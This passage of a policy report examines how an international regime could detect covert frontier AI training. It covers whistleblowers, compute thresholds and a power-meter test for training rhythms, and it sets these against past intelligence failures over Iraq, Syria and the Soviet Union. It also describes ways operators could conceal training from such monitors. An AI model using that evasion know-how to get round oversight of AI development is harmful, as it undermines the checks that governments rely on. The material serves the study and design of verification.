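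A whole research programme might not be able to stay that small, because the other half of the innovations took more computing. Practitioners also report that many ideas work in small experiments and then fail in large ones, so researchers have to test the promising ones on bigger clusters. Those tests make the researchers easier to detect. The early research is the hardest to detect, although that is when a regime would have the most time to respond.

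Successful research also makes the later stages harder to detect. Scher and Thiergart cite an estimate that better methods cut the computing needed for a given level of ability by a factor of about three each year. At that rate, a model that took 10,000 H100s to train in 2022 would take about 1,000 two years later. Going by the table above, the project would then fit in a building that resembles a hotel instead of needing one with conspicuous cooling towers.

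### Money, messages and people

Scher lists 28 mechanisms for checking that nobody is breaking a ban on certain AI research. Most are for organisations or chips that the authorities already know about, such as automated reviews of a company's code. Eight are meant for covert projects:

- protected channels and rewards for whistleblowers
- intelligence gathering on people and organisations that seem likely to break the rules
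- intelligence gathering to find likely violators whom nobody has identified yet
- interviews with researchers and officials
- international search warrants and inspections
- public statements by leaders that taking part is a serious offence, even under orders
- lie detection
- sting operations

He ordered them by his informal view of which deserve the most attention. He does not count the leaders' statements as verification in the usual sense, though they might encourage people to come forward.

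Hiring and payments could help show what an AI project is for and who is funding it. Scher estimates that the number of people able to advance frontier AI is in the thousands or tens of thousands, few enough that an intelligence service might notice some of them changing jobs. If a dozen specialists in training large models left well-known laboratories for an obscure engineering firm, that would suggest a project and hint at its purpose. Payments for rented chips could show who was funding it. Neither would reveal how far the work had got. There might also be an innocent explanation, since ordinary companies want the same people and chips.

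A ban on the research might make an unexplained job easier to notice, because there would be fewer lawful jobs of the same kind. Scher guesses that a ban would cut the effort going into the research to between 1 and 10 per cent of its previous level, although he calls the figure speculative.

Intercepted communications vary greatly in value. During training, chips exchange enormous amounts of data, but this traffic stays inside the facility. Only a little data has to cross outside networks, and Koopmanschap and Barten expect that a careful operator could remove even that signal. Messages between people may be far more revealing. An official might write about what the project is for, who ordered it and when its leaders expect results, none of which appears in a satellite picture.

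Other governments may not believe a state's intelligence about an unfinished AI project. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) counts national intelligence as one of six separate ways to check compliance. It notes that a state may be able to use this method without anyone's permission, but that third parties find the results hard to verify. The evidence that the FBI withheld in the Sony case was also hard for outsiders to verify.

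An informant inside the project could in principle answer all four questions. Scher thinks that whistleblowers and intelligence gathering would probably be the most effective ways to detect covert projects. He cites the SEC, the American financial regulator, which offers whistleblowers 10 to 30 per cent of the penalties it collects and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. He suggests offering asylum to the whole family if an informant's government might punish their relatives. Baker and colleagues agree that whistleblower programmes are simple and have precedents, but warn that their effectiveness is unclear because it depends on how many people know the secret and how loyal they are.

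Some other mechanisms would seek the same knowledge from people who have not volunteered it. Inspectors could interview researchers, perhaps with an official from the researcher's own country present, and look for inconsistencies. Lie detectors might help, but scientists have not established that they are reliable for screening, so Scher would use the results only to prompt further investigation. Inspectors with a warrant could look for written records. Researchers usually keep notes of their ideas and experiments because the work is difficult, and those notes would be much better evidence of a project's purpose than the building where it took place. Short-notice inspections might find the notes before anyone could remove them. A sting might catch researchers or chip owners who were willing to join a forbidden project before a real one recruited them.

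A project that spreads its chips over many sites also risks being exposed by the people who know about it. MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026) considers a network of sites that are each too small to require registration under MIRI's draft treaty. Such a network would need tens of thousands of sites, and technicians would have to visit each one. MIRI argues that the organisers could never be sure that none of those technicians would report it, and concludes that the operation would be very unlikely to stay secret. MIRI is defending its own treaty, and it published this conclusion before the full study. Its reasoning is still plausible, because although smaller sites are harder to see from above, running more of them takes more people and more purchases.

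It is less reassuring about a project with 20 sites of 5,000 chips each, which is closer to what Scher and Thiergart had in mind, because a state might staff 20 sites with people it trusts.

AI may weaken this kind of evidence. If AI systems come to do most AI research, a project will need fewer human experts, so fewer people will be able to inform on it. Scher expects the balance to shift substantially within several years. He considers secret data centres the hardest problem for verification, and thinks they would matter even more once a project needed only chips. The authorities might then have to rely on the physical evidence, which is the weakest guide to a project's purpose.

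### Evidence that changes during the search

Evidence of an unfinished AI project, such as cooling towers and sales records, shows only what somebody could do, while the logs of a cyber attack record what the intruders did. A building full of chips may not break any rule, and whether it does can depend on how its owners use it later.

Investigators also have less help, because the suspect, rather than a victim, has the best records. Utilities, chip sellers and former employees may have useful evidence, but the project has usually done them no harm. People in Memphis did have a grievance against xAI, but it was about the turbines and would have been the same whatever the chips were computing.

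An unfinished project keeps developing while analysts study it. Epoch AI put Horinger at 41,000 H100-equivalents in mid-May 2026 and at 81,000 in mid-August. An analyst who spent those three months confirming the first figure would have ended up with about half the latest estimate. Sales records may not match the project's current state either. Epoch AI explains that a chipmaker normally records a sale when it delivers to its immediate customer, which may be a server assembler. The chips can then take weeks or months more to install.

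The people running an AI project can respond to an investigation by moving the work, hiding it or stopping it. Earlier satellite pictures would survive, but each shows only how a site looked on one day. Inspectors who arrive after the chips have gone may learn very little about what the project was building. If the work has stopped, the regime may have achieved its purpose without anyone establishing whether there was a violation.

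## How can a forbidden project be told from ordinary AI work?

A data centre's owner and chip count do not show whether anyone there is breaking a rule. The dual-use problem is that an operator can switch the same chips between serving customers and training new models without changing anything a satellite could see.

Training a model means adjusting its parameters, the numbers (often billions of them) that determine how it responds. Inference means running the finished model. Under the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, small training runs would need no permission, medium ones would need approval, and large ones would be illegal. Inspectors would first try to establish whether the chips were doing inference or training, but finding training would not be enough to show a violation, because some training would be lawful. Scher (2025) acknowledged in *What Would it Take to Stop the Development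 of Superintelligence?* that telling benign AI from dangerous AI is one of the main difficulties in checking compliance.

### Why counting chips can mislead

Jason Ross Arnold, writing in AI Frontiers, imagines China stockpiling high-end chips for a nationwide cloud computing service. American officials see the stockpile, conclude that China is surging ahead in a race for superintelligence, and activate their plans for sabotage. China may then retaliate. The officials were right that China had the chips and that the chips could train a powerful model, but they misjudged what the chips were for, and better satellite pictures would not have corrected that mistake.

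Arnold argues more generally that chips, computing power and data centres are unreliable proxies for progress, because progress also depends on new algorithms, new model architectures and ways of learning more from the same data. His main example is R1, a model that the Chinese company DeepSeek released in January 2025. DeepSeek developed it with much less money and infrastructure than leading American models required, which its developers attributed partly to better algorithms. Senior officials from both the Biden and Trump administrations said it had surprised them. An analyst who relied on chip counts would have underestimated DeepSeek and overestimated China in the cloud example.

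In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang put more trust in computing power, which they call the most robust tracker of AI capabilities. They report a correlation of 96.5 per cent between the computing used to train models and the models' overall abilities.

The two positions are more compatible than they look. The models behind that correlation range from about 10^22 to 10^25 FLOP, a thousandfold difference. Over that range, a model that matches another with a third of the computing barely weakens the correlation, although the difference would matter a great deal to a government trying to judge which of two rivals was ahead. The correlation also concerns computing that developers had already used for particular models. An analyst who counts chips in a warehouse does not know how much of their capacity, if any, will be used for training. The correlation is therefore a reasonable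 argument for limiting the size of training runs, but a much weaker one for inferring a rival's intentions from its purchases.

Arnold recommends tracking more things, including algorithms, skilled people and energy. That should help, but researchers can keep a new algorithm in a few files and in their heads, so outsiders would probably need a source inside the project to learn about it. Arnold also expects states to spread false information to make their progress look slower than it is, since a state that fears sabotage has good reason to seem behind.

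### How a limit can define an offence

After a cyber attack, the harm makes the offence obvious. Investigators of the Sony attack didn't have to decide whether disabling thousands of the company's computers was acceptable. Wildeford argues in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work* that nuclear deterrence works partly because a nuclear attack is a clear red line. AI development has no equally clear moment at which a government can say that a rival has done something wrong.

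A rule can create a dividing line between forbidden and ordinary AI work. In many countries, driving with more than a set amount of alcohol in the blood is an offence, so police don't have to show that the driver was swerving or slow to react. Some people over the limit could have driven home safely, and some under it couldn't.

A computing threshold usually limits the total FLOP in one training run, although a regime can also limit how many FLOP a cluster can perform each second. Scher and colleagues would have preferred to limit what a model can do, but they chose to limit computing because inspectors can count operations, whereas nobody can confidently predict a new model's abilities before training it. A numerical limit also means the parties don't have to argue over what "dangerous" means. Scher and colleagues cite a 1974 treaty in which the United States and the Soviet Union capped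 underground nuclear tests at 150 kilotons.

The draft treaty also removes the need for inspectors to establish intent. If a developer exceeds the limits without authorisation, the parties must assume that it was trying to create superintelligence. This makes enforcement simpler, but it would treat a team that trained an oversized translation model the same as one that was trying to build superintelligence.

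Proposals for where to set the limit differ by a factor of a thousand. *How to Catch a GPU* compares the draft treaty with *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* by Al Ramiah and colleagues, *A Narrow Path* by Miotti and colleagues, and Anthony Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human*. The last column of the table is calculated from the rated speed of an H100. Real training runs would take longer, because chips rarely reach that speed.

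| Proposal | Training forbidden above | Licence or monitoring above | Time for 10,000 H100s to reach the ban |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | 10^24 FLOP | 10^22 FLOP | 28 hours |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | 10^25 FLOP | Not specified | 12 days |
| Miotti and colleagues | 10^27 FLOP | 10^25 FLOP | 3.2 years |
| *Keep the Future Human* | 10^27 FLOP | 10^25 FLOP | 3.2 years |

A site with 10,000 H100s is about the smallest that analysts can reliably pick out in satellite pictures. Such a site could exceed a limit of 10^24 operations in little more than a day, and smaller, unnoticed sites could exceed it within weeks. Only much larger sites could quickly exceed a limit of 10^27. A high limit is therefore easier to enforce, but it lets developers get much closer to whatever point turns out to be dangerous.

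Scher and colleagues set the limit at 10^24 FLOP to leave a margin for error, and did not expect models at that level to be dangerous. The limit is about a third of the 3 × 10^24 FLOP that DeepSeek used to train V3, a model near the leading edge in August 2025. By mid-2025, developers had already trained between 50 and 100 models above the limit. Someone who broke the rule might therefore be doing no more than many companies had done lawfully a few years earlier. Under a limit of 10^27 FLOP, by contrast, training DeepSeek-V3 would use about 0.3 per cent of the allowance.

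Any limit will cover some harmless work. A medical model or a system for self-driving cars might need a lot of computing without bringing anyone closer to superintelligence. The draft treaty would let its technical body authorise exceptions for such work, even above 10^24 FLOP. The head of that body would decide what was safe, and either the United States or China could veto the decision. The parties would then be arguing again about what is dangerous, at least when someone asked for an exception.

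Some dangerous work will also fall below the limit, and more will as methods improve. If the computing needed for a given level of ability keeps falling by a factor of three a year, a model that takes 10^27 FLOP to train today will take 10^24 a little over six years from now. Progress can come in jumps. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the architecture behind today's language models, cut the computing needed by a factor of 7.2, equivalent to about two years of ordinary progress. Developers can improve results by having a finished model do more computing on each question, which a training limit does not count.

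The drafters' two main answers to this are banning research into better methods and letting the head of the technical body change the limits immediately when delay would be a security risk. A change would lapse after thirty days unless the treaty's governing council approved it. If the limits changed, investigators would have to establish when a training run took place as well as how large it was.

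If a developer declares a training run, inspectors would have much better evidence than a chip count. Before any run between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP, the developer would have to give the technical body supervised access to all its code and data. American and Chinese inspectors at the site would both have to approve the run in writing, and the code could use only techniques from an approved list. An unfamiliar technique would be evidence that somebody had been doing forbidden research. These checks would not help against a developer who claims to be doing only inference but trains a model.

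### Looking for training in a data centre's power use

*Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) proposes a way to check such a claim. It assumes that inspectors already know about the data centre and have attached a meter to its power supply, where the operator cannot tamper with it. The method relies on chips behaving differently when they train a model together than when they serve customers.

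During training, thousands of chips work in step. They all calculate for a moment and then exchange their results, repeating the cycle about once a second. Power use falls by roughly 30 per cent during each exchange. Because every chip has to wait for the slowest one, power use rises and falls across the whole building at once. Inference usually has no such shared rhythm, because customers' requests begin and end at different times.

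Kimpson and colleagues found that, to record the cycle, the meter must take at least two readings a second, each averaged over no more than half a second. With one reading a second, the test detected only 33 per cent of training runs. A meter that averages over a whole second does about as badly, because each reading then covers a complete rise and fall.

The rhythm also drifts, for example when chips overheat or a network link becomes congested. This defeats simpler tests that look for a single steady frequency. One of them found 98 per cent of runs when there was no drift and only 23 per cent when there was a moderate amount. Kimpson and colleagues instead adapted a method that physicists and engineers use to follow faint, wandering signals in sonar and gravitational-wave recordings:

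1. Take five minutes of readings and divide them into 36 overlapping pieces, each 16 seconds long.
2. In each piece, measure how strongly the power fluctuates at 23 frequencies between about 0.3 and 1.7 cycles a second. The score for each frequency is the natural logarithm of its strength divided by the median strength in that piece.
3. Choose one frequency from each piece so that the scores add up to as much as possible, after subtracting one point for every step up or down the list of frequencies between one piece and the next.
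4. Divide the total by the number of pieces, and report training if the result is above a threshold.

The penalty in the third step lets the test follow a slow drift but lowers the score for linking unrelated peaks. In one simulated recording of ordinary inference, the best score was 0.73, below the threshold of about 0.91.

At that threshold, the test gives a false alarm for 1 per cent of five-minute recordings from data centres whose main job is inference. It detected at least 96 per cent of training runs when the operator made no attempt to hide them, and missed some only when the rhythm drifted a great deal. Small background training jobs used some of the power in both kinds of simulated data centre, so the test had to distinguish the main job from them.

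Kimpson and colleagues also tried eight ways of hiding the rhythm at various strengths, making 46 settings in all. The test still found at least 95 per cent of runs in 43 of them. But the strongest concealment they tested hid up to 73 per cent of five-minute recordings, so they looked at what inspectors could learn by watching for a whole day.

A day contains 288 five-minute recordings. If each recording from an innocent site had a 1 per cent chance of raising a false alarm, inspectors could expect about three a day. Kimpson and colleagues avoid this by combining the recordings. For each one they calculate p, which is roughly the share of innocent recordings that score at least as high, and convert it into a multiplier of 1/(2√p). A recording with a p of 1 per cent gives a multiplier of 5, and one with a p of 50 per cent gives about 0.7. They multiply these together as the day goes on and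 raise an alarm if the product exceeds 1,000. In theory, this keeps the chance of ever raising a false alarm at a given innocent site below 0.1 per cent. In 2,000 simulated days without a hidden training run, the method raised three false alarms.

Against the strongest concealment, the combined test caught 44 per cent of runs within an hour, 75 per cent within six hours and 87 per cent within a day. It would probably never have caught most of the remaining 13 per cent, because their recordings looked too much like those of innocent runs.

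In a small experiment, an operator who hid a run this way needed 93 per cent more computing to train an equally good model. The experiment used a tiny model on a single chip, and nobody knows whether the increase would be similar for a leading model.

A day may also be too long to wait. A campus like Huawei's at Horinger, with about 81,000 H100-equivalents, could in principle perform 10^24 FLOP in under four hours. The 87 per cent figure is therefore more relevant to a regime with a high limit, where a forbidden run would last weeks or months.

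### What an alarm from the meter would mean

All these detection rates come from simulated power readings. The simulated training is based on published measurements, but Kimpson and colleagues had to build their own model of inference and have not checked it against recordings from a real data centre. The false-alarm rates are reliable only if that model is realistic. The researchers suggest that inspectors could instead calibrate the test on each site's own readings from a time when it was not training. However, inspectors may find it difficult to be sure of such a time at a site they already suspect. The researchers plan to measure real training on many chips but do not yet have the equipment.

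Harmless work can also produce a rhythm. A company might run a model on a large batch of stored questions, or dedicate some servers to reading incoming prompts under constant demand. The circuit that manages an AI chip's power can also fluctuate within the frequency range the test searches. Gravitational-wave researchers keep lists of known interference and discard signals that match it. Inspectors could keep a similar list for each data centre, but they would need access to the equipment to compile it.

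The test would also detect the rhythm of lawful training. A data centre might, for example, have permission to train a self-driving system or make small adjustments to an existing model. The meter also cannot reliably measure how much computing a training run has used if the operator is trying to mislead inspectors. So the test could cast serious doubt on a claim that a site does only inference, but it could not show that a run had passed 10^24 FLOP.

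Sensors closer to the chips may do better. Kimpson and colleagues cite a study in which a probe on a single chip's power cables distinguished training from inference and other work with 97 per cent accuracy. In another, the chips' own readings identified training 98.2 per cent of the time, but this fell to 43 to 87 per cent for the hardest workloads once someone had disguised them. Both methods require much closer access, and the second relies on hardware that the suspect controls. They would still only detect training, not show what it was for.

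### Evidence of intent and capability

A treaty with a firm limit can often work without that explanation, but MAIM can't, because a state considering sabotage needs evidence of what a project's leaders intend and what its models can do. A meter doesn't measure either of these things.

Internal plans are probably the best evidence of intent, if they are specific. Arnold notes that all the major American AI companies have said they are aiming for superintelligence or for artificial general intelligence, usually understood as AI that matches people at most tasks. China's leading companies talk more about the national goal of AI leadership by 2030. If stated ambition were enough to justify sabotage, every major American developer would be a legitimate target, including data centres that were only serving customers. A document that assigned specific chips to a specific training run on a set date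 would be much more informative. In Arnold's cloud example, a price list and a few contracts with future customers might have prevented the crisis.

Foreign intelligence services might be able to get such documents. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang claim that a single undisclosed flaw in iPhones or in Slack, a workplace messaging service, would be enough to spy on AI projects at most companies. Arnold agrees that security at Western laboratories is lax but thinks Chinese ones are probably much harder to infiltrate. A secret government project would presumably be harder still. Intelligence services could therefore end up with the best evidence about the companies least likely to be hiding anything.

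Evaluations, which are tests of what a model can do, are the most direct evidence of capability. Under the draft treaty, inspectors could ask for saved copies of a model during an approved training run and order a pause if they found worrying abilities. But an evaluation needs a model to test, and Scher and colleagues want to stop dangerous models before their training is finished. An evaluation may also be weak evidence of intent, since the same hacking skills can be useful for attack and defence.

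The people running an evaluation may also misjudge it. OpenAI, for example, realised only about a week after the attack on Hugging Face that its own test had caused it. Outside inspectors would usually know less about a model than its developer does.

Insiders could explain what the documents and test results mean. An engineer might know whether a new cluster was for a cloud service or for training a much larger model, and a manager might know who had asked for it. But many insiders see only part of a project. Someone who maintains the cooling system may not know what the chips are computing, and a researcher may understand a new algorithm without knowing how much computing power the company plans to use on it.

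In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang also propose using the threat of sabotage to get inspections, so that states would not have to rely on spying alone. They compare this with the Open Skies Treaty, under which countries accepted unarmed flights over their territory to show that they were not hiding missile deployments. Flights would be less useful here, because inspectors would already know where the data centre was and would see only its roof. Their more relevant proposal is an AI system that would read a developer's code and commands on site and tell the other side only whether the facility was creating new destabilising models. This could protect trade secrets, though the three authors admit that the idea is speculative. States would still have to agree on what counts as destabilising.

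## How accurate have early judgements been?

Governments have often had to judge secret weapons programmes before the programmes did any harm. In a few cases, investigators later reached the sites or the people involved and could check the judgement. American and British intelligence services reported weapons in Iraq that were not there. American analysts recognised a hidden reactor in Syria but had little evidence of what it was for. Western governments suspected for years that the Soviet Union had a forbidden programme but did not realise how big it was.

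### Iraq, 2002 and 2003

In October 2002 the American intelligence agencies completed a National Intelligence Estimate, a joint assessment, on Iraq's weapons. Most of them judged with moderate confidence that Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear weapons programme and would probably have a bomb by the end of the decade if nobody stopped it. They had high confidence that Iraq already possessed biological weapons. Five months later an American-led coalition invaded.

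The Iraq Survey Group, which searched the country after the invasion, found that both judgements were wrong. It concluded that Iraq had not tried to rebuild its ability to make nuclear weapons after 1991. Iraq had also destroyed its biological weapons, and probably its remaining stocks of biological agent, in 1991 and 1992.

Two official inquiries examined what went wrong with pre-war intelligence on Iraq's weapons of mass destruction. The WMD Commission's *Report to the President of the United States* (2005) covers the American agencies, which the commission called "dead wrong" in almost all their pre-war judgements. The Committee of Privy Counsellors' *Review of Intelligence on Weapons of Mass Destruction* (2004), often called the Butler report, covers British intelligence.

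The agencies erred partly because they had made the opposite mistake before. In November 1990 American analysts thought Iraq was unlikely to have a nuclear weapon until the late 1990s. After the Gulf War of 1991 they learned that Iraq had been much closer than almost anyone expected. Allison and Herzog (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation*, note that the international safeguards system had largely missed the programme too. The agencies had also estimated that Iraq might have made up to 1,000 litres of biological agent before the war. In 1995 Iraq admitted to 30,165 litres, only after inspectors confronted it with evidence of suspicious imports and Saddam Hussein's son-in-law defected.

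For the rest of the 1990s American analysts were fairly careful. In 1997 they estimated that Iraq would need five to seven years to produce the material for a bomb, but admitted they could not tell whether that period had already begun. Inspectors left Iraq in 1998, and at the end of 2000 American agencies still had no firm evidence that Iraq had restarted its nuclear programme.

Their view began to change in March 2001, when they learned that Iraq was trying to buy high-strength aluminium tubes. The CIA thought the tubes were for centrifuges, machines that spin uranium gas at high speed as a step towards making bomb material. Iraq said they were for rockets.

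The government's own experts disagreed about the tubes, and each group doubted the use it knew best. Conventional weapons specialists at an Army intelligence centre thought the tubes were a poor choice for rockets, while nuclear specialists at the Department of Energy thought they were poorly suited to centrifuges. But the tubes had the same material and exact dimensions as those in rockets that Iraq had declared to inspectors in 1996. The Iraq Survey Group later concluded that Iraq had wanted them for 81-millimetre rockets, as the Department of Energy had thought.

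Analysts who favoured the centrifuge theory dismissed this match. Iraq had hidden a nuclear programme before, so they treated its explanation as a cover story. The WMD Commission observes that they then took both confirming and contradictory facts as support, so almost nothing could disprove the theory. The owner of a large stock of AI chips could face the same problem if its government had once hidden a project, because a truthful statement that the chips were for a cloud service might only deepen suspicion.

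The Department of Energy was right about the tubes but still agreed that Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear programme. It relied on other equipment that Iraq was trying to buy and on reports that Iraq had sought uranium from Niger. One of its analysts later told the commission that the department had not wanted to deny the rebuilding just before a war, but also said that nobody had applied political pressure. A count of the agencies that supported the conclusion would have included the department, even though it had rejected the main evidence.

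The Niger reports, which the CIA had received from a foreign intelligence service, turned out to depend on forged documents. One document refers to "Wednesday, July 7, 2000", but that day was a Friday. A journalist gave a set of the documents to the American embassy in Rome on 9 October 2002. State Department analysts raised serious doubts that month, but CIA analysts did not obtain copies until several months later. On 28 January 2003 President George W. Bush told Congress that, according to the British government, Iraq had recently sought uranium in Africa. When the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) received the documents, its experts immediately recognised them as forgeries. The CIA withdrew the original reports in early April, after the invasion began.

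The Committee of Privy Counsellors found that British officials had not seen the forgeries when they made their assessment and had other grounds for their claim. Several sources had indicated that Iraqi officials visited Niger in 1999 to acquire uranium. The committee thought this credible, though not proof that Iraq had bought any. The CIA decided in June 2003 that, without the forged documents, it no longer had enough evidence to conclude that Iraq had sought uranium abroad. The two inquiries therefore don't settle whether Iraq did so.

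### How one source became high confidence

The agencies had more confidence in the judgement that Iraq had biological weapons, although the evidence for it was weaker. It depended largely on a story invented by one Iraqi chemical engineer, whom American intelligence code-named Curveball. He told a foreign intelligence service that Iraq was making biological agents in mobile facilities. That service passed on what he said but did not give the Americans direct access to him. Between January 2000 and September 2001 the Defense Department circulated almost 100 of his reports.

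The agencies' language became firmer. In December 2000 they wrote that they could not confirm whether Iraq had produced biological agents. In October 2001 CIA analysts judged that Iraq was still producing at least three. In September 2002 George Tenet, the CIA's director, told senators "we know" that Iraq could produce biological agents in mobile units.

More reports had arrived, but the crucial ones came from the same man, codenamed Curveball. The WMD Commission warns that daily reports on one subject can seem to confirm each other even when they all come from a single source. Serious doubts about Curveball arose before Colin Powell, the secretary of state, presented the case against Iraq to the United Nations. Nobody told Powell about these doubts, although he was trying to remove questionable material from his speech at the time.

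The October 2002 estimate contained some warnings. According to The Vindicator's *INTELLIGENCE Report*, the agencies admitted that they lacked specific information on many key aspects of Iraq's weapons programmes. They also had low confidence in their ability to judge when Saddam Hussein would use such weapons. But they expressed high confidence that Iraq had biological weapons. That rating was a mistake, because the evidence came largely from one man whom the Americans could not question.

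British analysts were franker in private than the government was in public. In March 2002 the Joint Intelligence Committee, made up of intelligence agency heads and other senior officials, called the intelligence on Iraq's weapons "sporadic and patchy". The committee had very little intelligence on chemical weapons, and thought it would probably not detect a decision by Iraq to begin making chemical or biological weapons. If so, the lack of any sign of production offered little reassurance, though it was no reason to believe that production was under way.

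Six months later the British government published a dossier on the authority of the Joint Intelligence Committee. It omitted warnings that some of the judgements rested on little evidence, and did not mention that Iraq would have had to re-engineer the aluminium tubes substantially before using them in centrifuges. The Committee of Privy Counsellors found no deliberate distortion. It thought analysts had tended to over-react to earlier errors, which risked worst-case estimates losing their caveats and becoming the accepted view.

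In 1990 and 1991, British officials received a few doubtful reports that Iraq might have plague as a weapon. The committee thought the officials had been right to take precautions at the time. Over the next twelve years they received little new intelligence, most of it historical or unconvincing. But they went on listing plague until March 2003, describing Iraqi possession sometimes as possible and sometimes as probable.

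The governments had one more chance to discover the mistake when United Nations inspectors returned to Iraq in late 2002. By early 2003 it was clear that the inspectors were finding very little, and the committee was surprised that neither policymakers nor intelligence officials re-examined the quality of the earlier intelligence. It also concluded that inspectors in the 1990s had done more to dismantle Iraq's programmes than people had realised, and had provided much of the reliable knowledge about them. This is encouraging for a treaty that gives inspectors access to data centres, but less so for states that would have to rely on spying, as under MAIM.

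Western governments had been more accurate about Saddam Hussein's ambitions than about what he possessed. On the evidence available in mid-2004, the committee concluded that Iraq had intended to resume its forbidden programmes once sanctions weakened or ended. Iraq was also developing missiles with a longer range than the United Nations allowed.

According to the Iraq Survey Group, only a handful of Saddam's closest advisers knew about some of his decisions to halt nuclear work and destroy weapons. The WMD Commission accepts that doubts would have remained even if one of those advisers had talked, but it thinks the agencies should have been less wrong and, above all, should have told policymakers how little they knew. The commission's account does not cover how policymakers used the intelligence, which The Vindicator reports it had no authority to examine.

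### Syria's al-Kibar site, 2007

American analysts had seen satellite pictures of a large building at al-Kibar, near the Euphrates in eastern Syria, but could not tell what it was for. In the spring of 2007 Israel gave the United States photographs taken inside the building. They showed a reactor that closely resembled the one at Yongbyon in North Korea, which produces plutonium for nuclear weapons. Syria had added outer walls and a roof that hid the resemblance from above.

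Senior American intelligence officials said publicly on 24 April 2008 that they had high confidence that the building had contained a nuclear reactor and that North Korea had helped to build it. They had only low confidence that the reactor was part of a weapons programme, because they had not found the plant that Syria would have needed to separate plutonium from the used fuel. They still believed that the reactor was meant for weapons, because it was not set up to generate electricity and was poorly suited to research.

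The rating influenced President Bush's decision not to bomb the site. He wrote in his memoirs that Ehud Olmert, the Israeli prime minister, had asked him to bomb it. Bush refused because his intelligence agencies would not say that the site was part of a weapons programme, and he proposed diplomacy backed by the threat of force. Israel agreed with the United States about what the building was, but thought they knew enough to destroy it, and bombed it on 6 September 2007.

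Syria denied that it had been building a reactor, cleared the ruins and put up another building on the site. IAEA inspectors visited in June 2008 and found particles of processed uranium. In May 2011 the agency concluded that the building was very likely a nuclear reactor, which Syria should have declared. No public investigation has established what Syria intended to do with the plutonium, and the bombing and clearance removed evidence that might have helped.

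Early attribution succeeded here, at least in identifying what the building was and who had helped with it. The remaining gap is common in nuclear intelligence. Allison and Herzog explain that scientists can do the final work on a bomb in small laboratories or scattered buildings, so outsiders concentrate on the production of plutonium and enriched uranium, which is easier to observe. A state may also build its abilities under cover of a civilian programme and put off the decision about weapons, which Allison and Herzog call hedging. When a government is hedging, even a perfectly placed spy could not report a final decision, because nobody has made one.

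### The Soviet Union's Biopreparat

The 1972 Biological Weapons Convention banned developing biological weapons but did not provide for routine inspections. The Soviet Union joined it and soon afterwards created Biopreparat, whose civilian work on vaccines and medicines gave it cover for developing weapons. An outsider would have seen laboratories and fermentation equipment, which a pharmaceutical company also needs.

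Western intelligence services had some grounds to suspect a Soviet biological weapons programme. In April 1979 an anthrax outbreak killed more than 60 people in Sverdlovsk, a city with a military biological facility. In 1980 the United States publicly raised the possibility that the Soviet Union had violated the Biological Weapons Convention. Soviet officials blamed infected meat, and some respected Western scientists found this plausible. In 1984 the American government stated that the Soviet Union was maintaining an offensive programme in breach of the convention. It was right, but it knew little about the programme's size or Biopreparat's role in it.

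That changed in October 1989, when Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of a Biopreparat institute in Leningrad, defected to Britain. He described a much larger and more advanced effort than analysts had expected. Britain and the United States complained privately to the Soviet leadership. In January 1991 their experts visited several Biopreparat sites, where their hosts still denied that there was an offensive programme. The Russian president, Boris Yeltsin, acknowledged the programme in 1992.

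Later that year Ken Alibek, who had been Biopreparat's deputy director, moved to the United States and gave a fuller account. He estimated that the organisation had employed tens of thousands of people. Other specialists dispute some of his technical claims, but few doubt that the programme was enormous.

Western governments had therefore spent about fifteen years without a realistic picture of one of the largest violations of an arms control treaty. Such violations may be rare, but a single missed one can be very large. Employing tens of thousands of people did not guarantee that the program would leak, which is a reason for caution about MIRI's argument that a hidden network with a large technical staff would be very unlikely to stay secret. The comparison is imperfect, because the Soviet Union could control its citizens' travel and communications much more tightly than most governments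 can today.

In the Sverdlovsk case, investigators also had victims, a place and an approximate date, all of which an ongoing project normally lacks. Even so, the cause remained in dispute for more than a decade. In 1994 a team under the American biologist Matthew Meselson, who had earlier considered the meat explanation plausible, published a map showing that most victims had been in a narrow zone downwind of the military facility on a single day. The team could make the map because Russia had become open enough for them to interview families there.

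### The surprise at DeepSeek's R1

The best-known misjudgement of an AI project so far concerned DeepSeek, a company that was not hiding. Its R1 model surprised American officials in January 2025. It also surprised many leading AI developers, according to The Cipher Brief, a national security publication quoted by AI Frontiers. The Cipher Brief took this as a sign that the intelligence agencies had done some initial research but had not warned anyone about what DeepSeek had achieved.

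That is a reasonable guess, but it is not strong evidence about the agencies. They may have written a warning that few people read, or that officials read but did not believe. AI Frontiers says, more cautiously, that R1 possibly shocked the intelligence community too. No public inquiry has compared the agencies' earlier assessments with the facts, as the two inquiries did for Iraq.

Before R1, people misjudged how close a Chinese developer with limited resources was to the leading American models, which they could not tell from chip counts. They knew who had made R1, and it does not count as a false negative in this report's sense because no restraint regime had forbidden it.

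Some more useful evidence was public, however. In December 2024, DeepSeek had released V3, the model it built R1 on, with a technical paper on how it had trained V3. Scher suggests that a regime should monitor published AI research for signs of forbidden work, as the IAEA does with scientific literature on nuclear topics. A service that did this well might have been less surprised by R1. Scher expects the method to work mainly against people who are not trying to hide, such as researchers who publish forbidden results out of conviction. A covert project would presumably stop publishing, but a productive group's sudden silence might be a weak clue.

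The reaction to R1 could also affect later judgements. After 1991, analysts who had underestimated Iraq were too ready to believe it was hiding weapons. Officials who feel they underestimated DeepSeek might likewise assume that the next Chinese laboratory is further ahead than it looks. There is no evidence yet that this has happened.

### What the weapons cases have in common

In all three weapons cases, evidence from inside did most to settle the arguments among outsiders. It came from searches and interviews after the invasion in Iraq, from the photographs of al-Kibar in Syria, and from defectors in the Soviet Union. But Curveball was also supposed to be an insider. Analysts could compare the al-Kibar photographs with a known reactor, whereas the Americans could not even question Curveball themselves.

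Denials were nearly useless as evidence. The Soviet Union and Syria lied when they denied having forbidden programmes. Iraq's denials were largely true by 2002, but they were hard to believe because it had obstructed inspectors for years. A government might obstruct inspectors to hide a weapon, protect other secrets or keep its enemies guessing. AI developers would also have ordinary commercial reasons for secrecy.

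Confidence ratings were not a reliable guide either. The ratings that American agencies gave can be set beside what investigators later found.

| American judgement | Stated confidence | What investigators later found |
|---|---|---|
| Iraq has biological weapons | High | False |
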